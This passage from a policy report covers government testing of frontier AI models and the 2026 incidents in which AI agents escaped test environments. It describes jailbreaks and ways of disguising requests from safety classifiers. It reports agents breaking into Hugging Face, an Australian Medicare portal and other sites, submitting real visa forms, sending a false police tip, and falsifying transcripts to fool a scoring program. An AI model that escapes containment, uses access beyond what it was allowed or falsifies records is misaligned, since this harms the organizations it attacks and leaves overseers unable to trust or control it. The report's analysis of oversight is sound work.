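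The objection is stronger when someone else is more likely to discover the problem. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim may well notice. If the sanction is again 100 and the chance of discovery is 80%, a developer that stays silent expects a penalty of 80. Full immunity would remove that deterrent, and the government would have found out anyway in four out of five cases. For a near miss inside a laboratory that only a few engineers saw, the chance of discovery might be 5%. Immunity would then remove a deterrent of only 5, and the government would get information that would otherwise almost certainly stay hidden.

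This suggests limiting a first trial to near misses and internal failures that harmed nobody outside the company. It could exclude deliberate violations and leave victims free to sue, as the EU does for companies in its sandboxes. The trial would be easier to run once developers have a duty to report near misses, because a safe harbor alone would let them report only the cases that make them look good. They could still report selectively if nobody could check their compliance, so it would help if regulators had another way to find out what a model can do, such as testing it themselves.

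## Government testing of frontier models

A government that can test a model itself doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of what the model does. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, so it can compare companies in a way that no single developer can. Its American counterpart, CAISI, signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Neither body can delay a model's release or require a developer to fix a problem.

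### How a test works

The American agreements covered access to each company's new models before and after public release, along with joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST announced at the time that the center also planned to work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

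What the evaluators can find depends on what the developer lets them see. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave them far more than a customer gets:

| What the developer provides | How it helps the testers |
|---|---|
| The finished product | They can attack it as an outsider would |
| A version of the model without safeguards | They can measure what the model is able to do, and develop an attack before facing the defenses |
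| Unreleased safeguards and internal documents | They can aim at likely weak points |
| Scores or reasoning from the monitoring system | They can see how close a failed attack came |
| A pause in account bans | They can continue after the system catches them |

Testers also need enough time with a model. A 2026 executive order asks American developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models, and the EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 business days for outside evaluators. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some private testers now have days instead of weeks, and that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

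Such limits make rare failures hard to find. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each task takes an hour and the developer allows 20 at a time, those runs take more than six days of continuous testing for one type of failure.

After a test, the evaluators tell the developer their findings, and the developer decides how to respond. The public may learn very little. UK AISI did publish its own evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. But when the British and American evaluators announced their work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in September 2025, both referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the details, so the fullest public accounts of those tests come from the companies themselves.

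### What the testers found and the companies fixed

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains that the American team used its early access to learn how ChatGPT Agent worked, then attacked the product after its release in July 2025. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for flaws, and OpenAI blocked the resulting attack within one business day. If the collaboration had ended on launch day, the team might never have found the flaws.

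UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

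In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering in some cases, and in others it corrected how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers further. It also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring system. This should be useful for longer than a single fix, because OpenAI can run the same attacks against later versions. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it revealed gaps in the product's configuration that could let harmful material through unchecked. Someone testing only the model's answers would probably have missed these gaps.

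Anthropic had the two evaluators attack its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that detect attempts to get past Claude's safeguards. The evaluators tested several versions, including ones protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. According to Anthropic, they found weaknesses before and after release, mostly ways of hiding instructions or disguising harmful requests from the classifiers. One discovery led the company to redesign the safeguard. The evaluators also built a system that automatically improved a weak attack until it became a universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its defenses when it published its account.

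In these cases the developers clearly learned from the testers and changed what they did. The evidence that safety improved is weaker. Anthropic gave no repair times and no figures for how much harder its safeguards had become to defeat. A count of a dozen reports doesn't measure how serious the flaws were or how many remain. A more informative measure would be how many hours a fresh team of testers, with the same skills and access, needed to break the safeguards before and after the repairs.

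### What the evaluators learned about testing

Both companies concluded that repeated testing with deep access finds more than a single test just before launch. The AI Security Institute also says that the companies' private tools and details of their safeguards improved its evaluations. Anthropic was in contact with the testers every day during critical periods. It gave them versions of its models with different amounts of protection, so they could develop an attack against an undefended model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defenses.

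Anthropic also compares this work with its public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. A developer has reason to use both, because bounties bring in many varied reports, while a specialist team can find subtle problems that require deep knowledge of the system.

Deep access helps government testers find flaws to fix, but it is a poor way to estimate the danger to the public. Some of those flaws would be much harder for an outsider to discover, because a criminal can't read a safeguard's internal documents or ask OpenAI to stop banning accounts. To estimate the danger, the evaluators would have to repeat their attacks under ordinary conditions. UK AISI's testers partly addressed this in their work with OpenAI by also considering how many warnings an attacker would have set off.

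### The nuclear classifier

Companies can hire people who are good at breaking safeguards, but much of the knowledge of how nuclear weapons work is classified, so they can't easily hire people who will share it. Anthropic therefore began working in April 2024 with the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency within the US Department of Energy.

The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which Anthropic turned into a classifier. The agency also supplied example prompts, checked the classifier's results and suggested improvements, and the two repeated this cycle to make the classifier more precise. The Energy Department's national laboratories also took part.

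Anthropic reported that in the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts with no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Because there were no false alarms, the 3.8% of all prompts that it got wrong were the 5.2% of weapons prompts that it missed. Weapons prompts must therefore have made up about 73% of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2), whereas in real use harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

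This makes the absence of false alarms weaker evidence that the classifier rarely raises them. Anthropic used "hundreds" of prompts. If there were 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would still have about a 20% chance of flagging none of those 80. On a service with millions of users, it would raise many false alarms.

The classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. This was a useful blind test, although the testers were only imitating people who want to build a bomb.

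Anthropic offered the approach to its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum. It described the approach as a blueprint that any developer could use to build similar safeguards with the NNSA, but named no company that had done so. The method should be fairly easy to copy. The agency's knowledge is harder to pass on, because officials have to decide what they can share with each company and spend time checking each classifier. A smaller developer that can't get that help may know how Anthropic built its classifier and still be unable to build a good one.

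### Shared software and joint exercises

Evaluators can share software much more freely than secret information. UK AISI's Inspect is an open-source toolkit for testing AI models. A researcher uses it to specify a set of tasks, the tools the model may use and a way of scoring the results, and can then run the same test on models from different companies. Developers can use it on models they haven't released, without giving anyone outside the company access. In June 2026, UK AISI published more of the software behind its evaluations in its Engineering Playbook.

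Test tasks are often better kept private. If a developer trains a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scored 95% on a test, it could mean that companies were training on it.

Harder tests can be expensive. EquiStamp, a private evaluation company, considered testing whether models could find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. To do this responsibly, it would have had to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Government evaluators may have an advantage because cybersecurity and defense agencies may already know of suitable flaws. The UK government says its cybersecurity center and defense scientists work closely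 with UK AISI.

National institutes have also tried to align their testing methods. In July 2025, UK AISI described a joint exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, which are particularly difficult to standardize for agents. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing each hacking task, an institute that gives it one attempt per task would record a success rate of 20%, while one that gives it ten attempts and counts any success would record about 89%. Officials in two countries could then disagree about how dangerous the model is even though it behaved the same way in both tests.

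The British institute has since agreed to share findings with Australia's and to work with Germany on AI safety. Developers would benefit if the institutes settled on common tests, because they could prepare for one evaluation instead of several. But the institutes would then miss the same problems, so each would be wise to keep some tests of its own.

Testing also has limits that better software may not remove. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

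### How Britain lost early access

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, to a limited set of American organizations. It didn't give the model to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. That same week, the institute tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rated as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

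The reason became clearer on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra, unless American officials had already finished testing it.

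Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that two days before the Politico report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Once a model is on public sale, the British testers can attack it as customers. But they still need the developer's help to get the unprotected versions and the internal documents, and any flaw they find is already in a product that people are using. They had even less access to Mythos 5.1, because it wasn't on public sale.

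The White House's reason justifies a short delay. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, the US government would want time to repair its own systems before more people can use it. A longer delay would also have hurt American users because, according to NIST, the 2025 improvements to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards came from evaluations that the two governments' testers had completed together.

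The administration reversed its position in October, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times that was based on a Telegraph report. Neither the companies nor the administration immediately confirmed the report. The reversal lets developers share models with the institute but doesn't oblige them to. The institute hadn't caused the dispute, and it couldn't settle it by demanding the models because it had no legal right to them.

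### The unpublished American framework

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* describes the US government's testing plan, which comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. National security agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. If a model scores above a secret threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

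The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized its framework for voluntary AI safety tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. It planned to discuss the tests with the developers. Officials didn't immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The framework was still secret when CBS News checked on September 10.

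Some secrecy is reasonable, because published hacking tasks would soon be useless as a test and a description of what the government fears most could help its enemies. But officials could tell developers and the public how the testing works without revealing the questions, including how long a test takes, who receives the results and whether a company can challenge them.

The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra assessor would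 add time and expense, and if the research centers took a week of the 30 days, the government would have less time for its own tests.

### Would developers share as much with an enforcer?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave all this deep access to bodies that couldn't fine them, so it doesn't show how much access they would have given a regulator with enforcement powers if it had asked.

The theory of disclosure suggests that companies would have given testers less information if the testers could have punished them. Suppose that fixing each flaw the testers find is worth 5 to the company. The company would welcome testers who can't punish it. If every finding brought a fine of 10, the company would lose 5 per flaw and prefer to keep the testers out. A law could then force it to let them in, as EU law does for general-purpose models. But it is easier to force a company to hand over documents and a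 working copy of the model than to make its engineers explain every week which parts of a safeguard worry them.

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos after the Department of Commerce raised concerns that users could get around its guardrails. The government later restored access. Jones doesn't link the ban to tests by CAISI, which is part of the same department. Still, a developer might now wonder whether a weakness it shows to the testers will reach officials who can stop its sales. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

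Anthropic nevertheless kept working with the government. It partnered with US officials to develop its program for vetting life sciences users of Mythos 5.1, and it appears to have followed the request about the British institute, though the request had no known legal force. So a government's power over a company's sales doesn't necessarily end cooperation. But a company that needs permission to sell its product may cooperate because it has to, and could still tell testers less than before. The public evidence doesn't show whether CAISI's access became more limited after the ban.

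OpenAI has said that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems and that Congress should build on the American center's work. This suggests that at least one developer finds government testing useful or tolerable. However, OpenAI proposed this as part of its case for a single set of national rules, which would spare it from dealing with different state laws. The center also can't currently fine anyone.

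A tester with no power to demand access depends on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He thought this dependence was partly why testing periods were short and access was limited. Chan was talking about private evaluators. Governments can offer more in return, such as classified knowledge, but they too could lose early access if they published something embarrassing to the developer.

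One way to reduce both problems would be to require developers to let the evaluator test their most capable models. A regulator could fine a developer for refusing or for hiding information, but not for flaws found in the test if the developer repaired them by an agreed date. In the example above, a company that gains 5 from each flaw would again have reason to help the testers find more. The evaluator would still need to tell the regulator about some findings, such as an immediate danger to life, much as NASA passes on pilots' reports of crimes and accidents. Developers would have to know in advance which findings it would report, because otherwise they might treat every tester as an enforcer.

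## What was reported and learned from the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had to explain how their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during training or testing. In several cases nobody outside the company had noticed, so the developer could decide whom to tell and when. US law gave little guidance on that decision. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that companies must disclose some breaches of personal data, and that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors. But a developer may have no clear duty to report alarming behavior in a test if the behavior harms no customers or investors and exposes no personal data.

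| Case | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Notice to government | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 10–13 | July 19, after early signs in May | OpenAI told the EU AI Office | From Hugging Face on July 16 and OpenAI on July 21 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | Email on September 10 | From Australia's prime minister on September 23 |
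| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Unclear | No formal report to the EU AI Office as of September 18 | From outside researchers on September 11 |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | By early October | Anthropic told the US government | From Anthropic on October 9 |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | From Anthropic on October 9 |

A report can arrive late because the developer doesn't notice the event, notices but waits to report it, or sends the report to someone who doesn't read it promptly, and all three happened in Australia.

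### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first signs to late May, when an internal team noticed an agent posting on an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the next problem didn't know how significant these signs were.

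On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out a piece of shared software. OpenAI's security team blocked a route the agents had used, rebuilt the software and let the tests resume. On July 8, agents were back on the internet, and two days later they began using stolen credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI had treated the July 4 outage as a software fault, when it was also a warning about the agents. NASA's staff made a similar mistake with the foam that struck space shuttles.

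KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. An alarm at OpenAI went off on July 19. The company connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had taken almost two months to understand the warnings.

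OpenAI's account then grew for five weeks. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary. A week later it added that its models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services. Around the same time, according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26. A regulator that had closed the case after the first notice would have missed most of this, so it makes sense for the EU's Code of Practice to ask for updates and a final report.

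OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent a total of six days at its offices. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work, and METR took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. People had previously believed only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

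The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is a problem for any reporting system, because investigators normally rely on such records to find out what an agent did.

The investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, and mostly the last week of that period. It left out the events of May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators said that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. The public got an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's own account of how its managers responded.

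OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New rules also clarify when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules would have helped in May, when the people who saw the warning signs and the people who later handled the response didn't have the same information. When OpenAI published its report, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

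The evidence that these changes made the models safer comes from OpenAI itself. The company calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitoring, so catching the same incident is an easy test. A better test would be whether the monitoring catches behavior that its designers haven't seen.

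California officials learned about the incident without a mandatory report. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below what the law defines as a catastrophe.

Sixteen days after Snow spoke, evidence came out that agents had falsified transcripts, which might have counted as a model deceiving its developer. The evidence might not have changed his answer, because the investigators found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scoring program, not people. Still, it shows why an agency should reconsider a case when new evidence comes out.

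### The dispute over EU law

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents". In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) write that the definition arguably doesn't cover the attack, because it didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, violate fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches in the definition, but the guidelines aren't binding.

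Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Much depends on what counts as harm to property. If it includes a company losing control of its servers, the Act covers many break-ins by AI agents. If it means only physical or large financial damage, a developer would not have to report most of them.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to tests, since it exempts research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

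OpenAI can more easily claim the exemption for the internal research model that carried out most of the attack, which it never intended to release, than for the agents running GPT-5.6 Sol that also took part. In its first statement, OpenAI distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the "pre-release" model. It would be odd if the Act covered a model when customers used it but not when its developer tested it with fewer safeguards.

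OpenAI may have reported the attack partly because it had signed the Code of Practice, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches among reportable incidents. Meta, which refused to sign, could more easily rely on the narrow reading. Unless the Commission or a court settles the question, the AI Office may hear about such incidents mainly from the companies that promised to report them.

### The Australian Medicare portal

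After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for other organizations that its models had affected. It found that on June 19 a model researching spending on medicines had broken into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, which was 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to tell the agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI wrote to the agency's address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email in a daily check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15.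 The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email was sent.

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government also had no quick way to pass on this kind of report. An inbox for website bug reports isn't suited to a company disclosing that its AI agent has already broken in. A named contact at the AI Safety Institute would probably have saved several days.

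The report also contained an apparent error. OpenAI wrote on September 10 that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Nineteen days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). An agency that believes nobody took its credentials has less reason to replace them quickly. OpenAI had spent four weeks on the case before it wrote the email, so the extra time didn't guarantee accuracy.

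Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on September 23 and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). OpenAI apologized on September 29. It also described its models' activity on the websites of three other Australian public bodies, two of them state agencies, and said it had found no access to individual medical or crime records there. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

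OpenAI said it had added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. It promised to help Australia develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. It also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee in October, SBS News reported in *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Albanese then called the company constructive and open, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

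Despite the delay, the information reached Services Australia, which began repairing the portal. The repair work is one of the more concrete safety gains from the incidents of 2026, since a criminal could have found the same flaw. The government also formed a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and gained another argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

### RubyGems and a German-language website

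OpenAI didn't make a general habit of formal reports like the one on Hugging Face. On September 11, independent security researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the more serious claim.

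According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company hadn't submitted a formal incident report. OpenAI also hadn't reported an incident in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

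If OpenAI's version of the RubyGems case is right, the company may have had nothing serious to report. But the AI Office would have needed the agents' records to check that version, and a developer that files no report also avoids giving the detailed account of causes that the Code requires. The Commission had warned the industry earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously, but the regulator learned about RubyGems from outsiders and could then question the company that had the evidence.

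On September 16, OpenAI disclosed further cases of its models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. This changed the company's practice, but OpenAI still decided which events to report.

### Anthropic's disclosures and Google's delay

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It later published a detailed assessment of the models' behavior. Its next disclosures, in October, were about stranger and less damaging events.

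In one 2026 incident, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

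Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of about two months, most of which passed before the discovery. A rule like California's, which counts the reporting deadline from discovery, would have made little difference. Anthropic would have had to monitor its tests better for the police to hear sooner.

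By August, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published accounts of test agents that reached the internet and did damage there, yet one of Anthropic's tests could still send visa forms to a live government website. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. That change was much broader than a repair to one test, but it came more than two months after the first public warnings.

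Google was slower to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google disclosed this nearly two months later, and only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Other developers could have used that time to check whether their own contractors' tests were properly isolated.

### What regulators did next

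On August 2, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and on August 24 it sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of these models in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help with cases like RubyGems, where the first warning came from outside the company.

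OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the office documents about their incidents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarizes. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers test models in environments the models can't break out of.

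The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organizations based in the EU. As of December 6, it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It hadn't announced formal proceedings, although some earlier accounts described the requests as an investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies to open in December or January.

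The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It had begun its inquiry that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

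The FTC has no general power to require incident reports. Merken and Scarcella explain that it can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as concealing known security weaknesses or making false claims about safeguards. Its inquiry may therefore reveal more about what companies told customers than about why agents escaped. If the agency keeps the documents confidential, other developers won't learn from them.

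California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. The White House demanded immediate disclosure of incidents. The October federal guidance appeared a week after Anthropic's latest disclosures, so officials had probably been writing it for some time. In it, they ask developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, which would have helped the investigators who found falsified transcripts at OpenAI.

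### Candor and legal risk

Hoefer argues that incident reports become more sensitive as they become more useful. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same facts against the company.

In its August report, OpenAI admitted that a team had seen unauthorized internet access in May and that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led to a faster response. Other developers can learn from this that they need a clear way to report such warnings. But evidence that staff saw the warning signs in May could also help prosecutors. Although the main US hacking law applies only to intentional access, Merken and Scarcella note that prosecutors could instead argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime.

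Legal caution may also explain the limits on the outside investigation, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Lawyers would probably want to control both. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Mission Local that the report barely dealt with the company's organizational failures. But three people could not have investigated everything in six days, and OpenAI itself published the most damaging fact about its response.

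Comparing Anthropic with Google gives some support to the worry about candor. Models from both companies broke into three organizations during tests. Anthropic disclosed its cases and may face formal EU proceedings. Google waited to disclose until a journalist asked, and Bloomberg's report doesn't name Google as a target. However, the Commission may have other reasons to treat the companies differently, including who ran the tests and where the victims were. Google may also have received the AI Office's general requests.

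Legal pressure hasn't stopped developers from reporting. Anthropic disclosed the visa forms and the police tip after the FTC had begun its inquiry, and OpenAI kept publishing new cases in September. None of these inquiries had publicly led to a penalty by early December, so the legal risk to companies was still mostly hypothetical. That risk may grow if a court or regulator uses a voluntary report to punish the company that wrote it.

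The contents of a report can also become public. OpenAI's first email to Services Australia was short and, apparently, wrong about credentials, and both journalists and parliament obtained it. Next time, a company's lawyers may want to check every sentence before the company sends a report, which would make reports more accurate but slower. Governments could reduce this delay by promising not to punish honest mistakes in a preliminary notice if the company corrects them promptly.

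Supporters of penalties can reply that without them, developers choose what to disclose. The incidents of 2026 support this. OpenAI waited four weeks to write to Australia and filed no formal EU report on RubyGems or the German-language website. Google told the public only when asked. In California, no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold, so developers could decide whether to tell the state.

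But penalties can't do much if the duty to report is unclear. The AI Office already had its enforcement powers when the RubyGems case became public, yet OpenAI filed no formal report. If the company reasonably believed that the event didn't count as a serious incident, a larger fine wouldn't have changed its decision, though a clearer definition might have.

Disclosure is also stronger evidence of a company's openness when no one else was likely to discover the incident. Hugging Face had already told the public about the intrusion when OpenAI admitted its role, and investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, so the admission shows little about how the company behaves when it could keep a secret. The Medicare case is better evidence, because Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach in almost three months when OpenAI reported it, though late and to the wrong inbox. Anthropic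 likewise reported visa forms that the State Department hadn't processed.

These disclosures suggest that developers sometimes report incidents they could probably have kept secret. They may do so out of conscience, to protect their reputation, or because they fear an employee will talk. The cases can't show how often developers conceal incidents instead, since those successfully concealed leave no public record.

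The evidence therefore fits Arlen and Kraakman's approach better than full immunity or equal punishment for every breach. A developer that promptly reports a test failure and preserves the records could receive a much lower penalty, while one that waits for a journalist or an outside researcher to reveal it would pay the full amount. The penalty would affect behavior only if the law clearly required developers to report such failures.

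### What changed and what remains unknown

The most important change at the companies was tighter control of internet access during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced restrictions, as did UK AISI. Each had suffered an incident of its own, so it is hard to tell whether they learned from each other's reports. OpenAI also extended some of its monitoring, previously used more selectively, to its internal work.

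Governments mostly changed how they collect information. The EU moved from cooperation to formal requests, Australia created a taskforce, and US agencies wrote guidance on a type of incident that state laws largely don't cover. California hasn't changed the threshold that excluded the Hugging Face attack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

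Regulators seem to have passed very little technical knowledge to developers. OpenAI's main repairs came from its own investigation, which drew on work by Hugging Face, outside security advisers, METR and Redwood Research. Regulators mainly asked questions and set expectations. This may change once the AI Office has compared replies from several developers, because it could then notice a weakness they share. But developers will benefit only if the office tells them what it found.

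A count of public incidents can't show whether these changes made AI safer, because many of the cases disclosed in August, September and October had happened months earlier. Some were found because OpenAI searched its old records after the Hugging Face attack. It would be more useful to run the same kind of test before and after the new controls are added and compare how often agents leave the permitted environment, including attempts that the controls block.

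The public cases are also a selected sample. Hugging Face noticed its own intruders, outside researchers revealed the RubyGems case, and a newspaper's question prompted Google's disclosure. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. California keeps its incident reports confidential, and even the versions that lawmakers see may have trade secrets removed, as CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect. Incidents that harm nobody outside the developer are the easiest to keep private, but they include the near misses that could warn other companies before an agent harms someone.

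## Evidence on regulatory capture in AI policy

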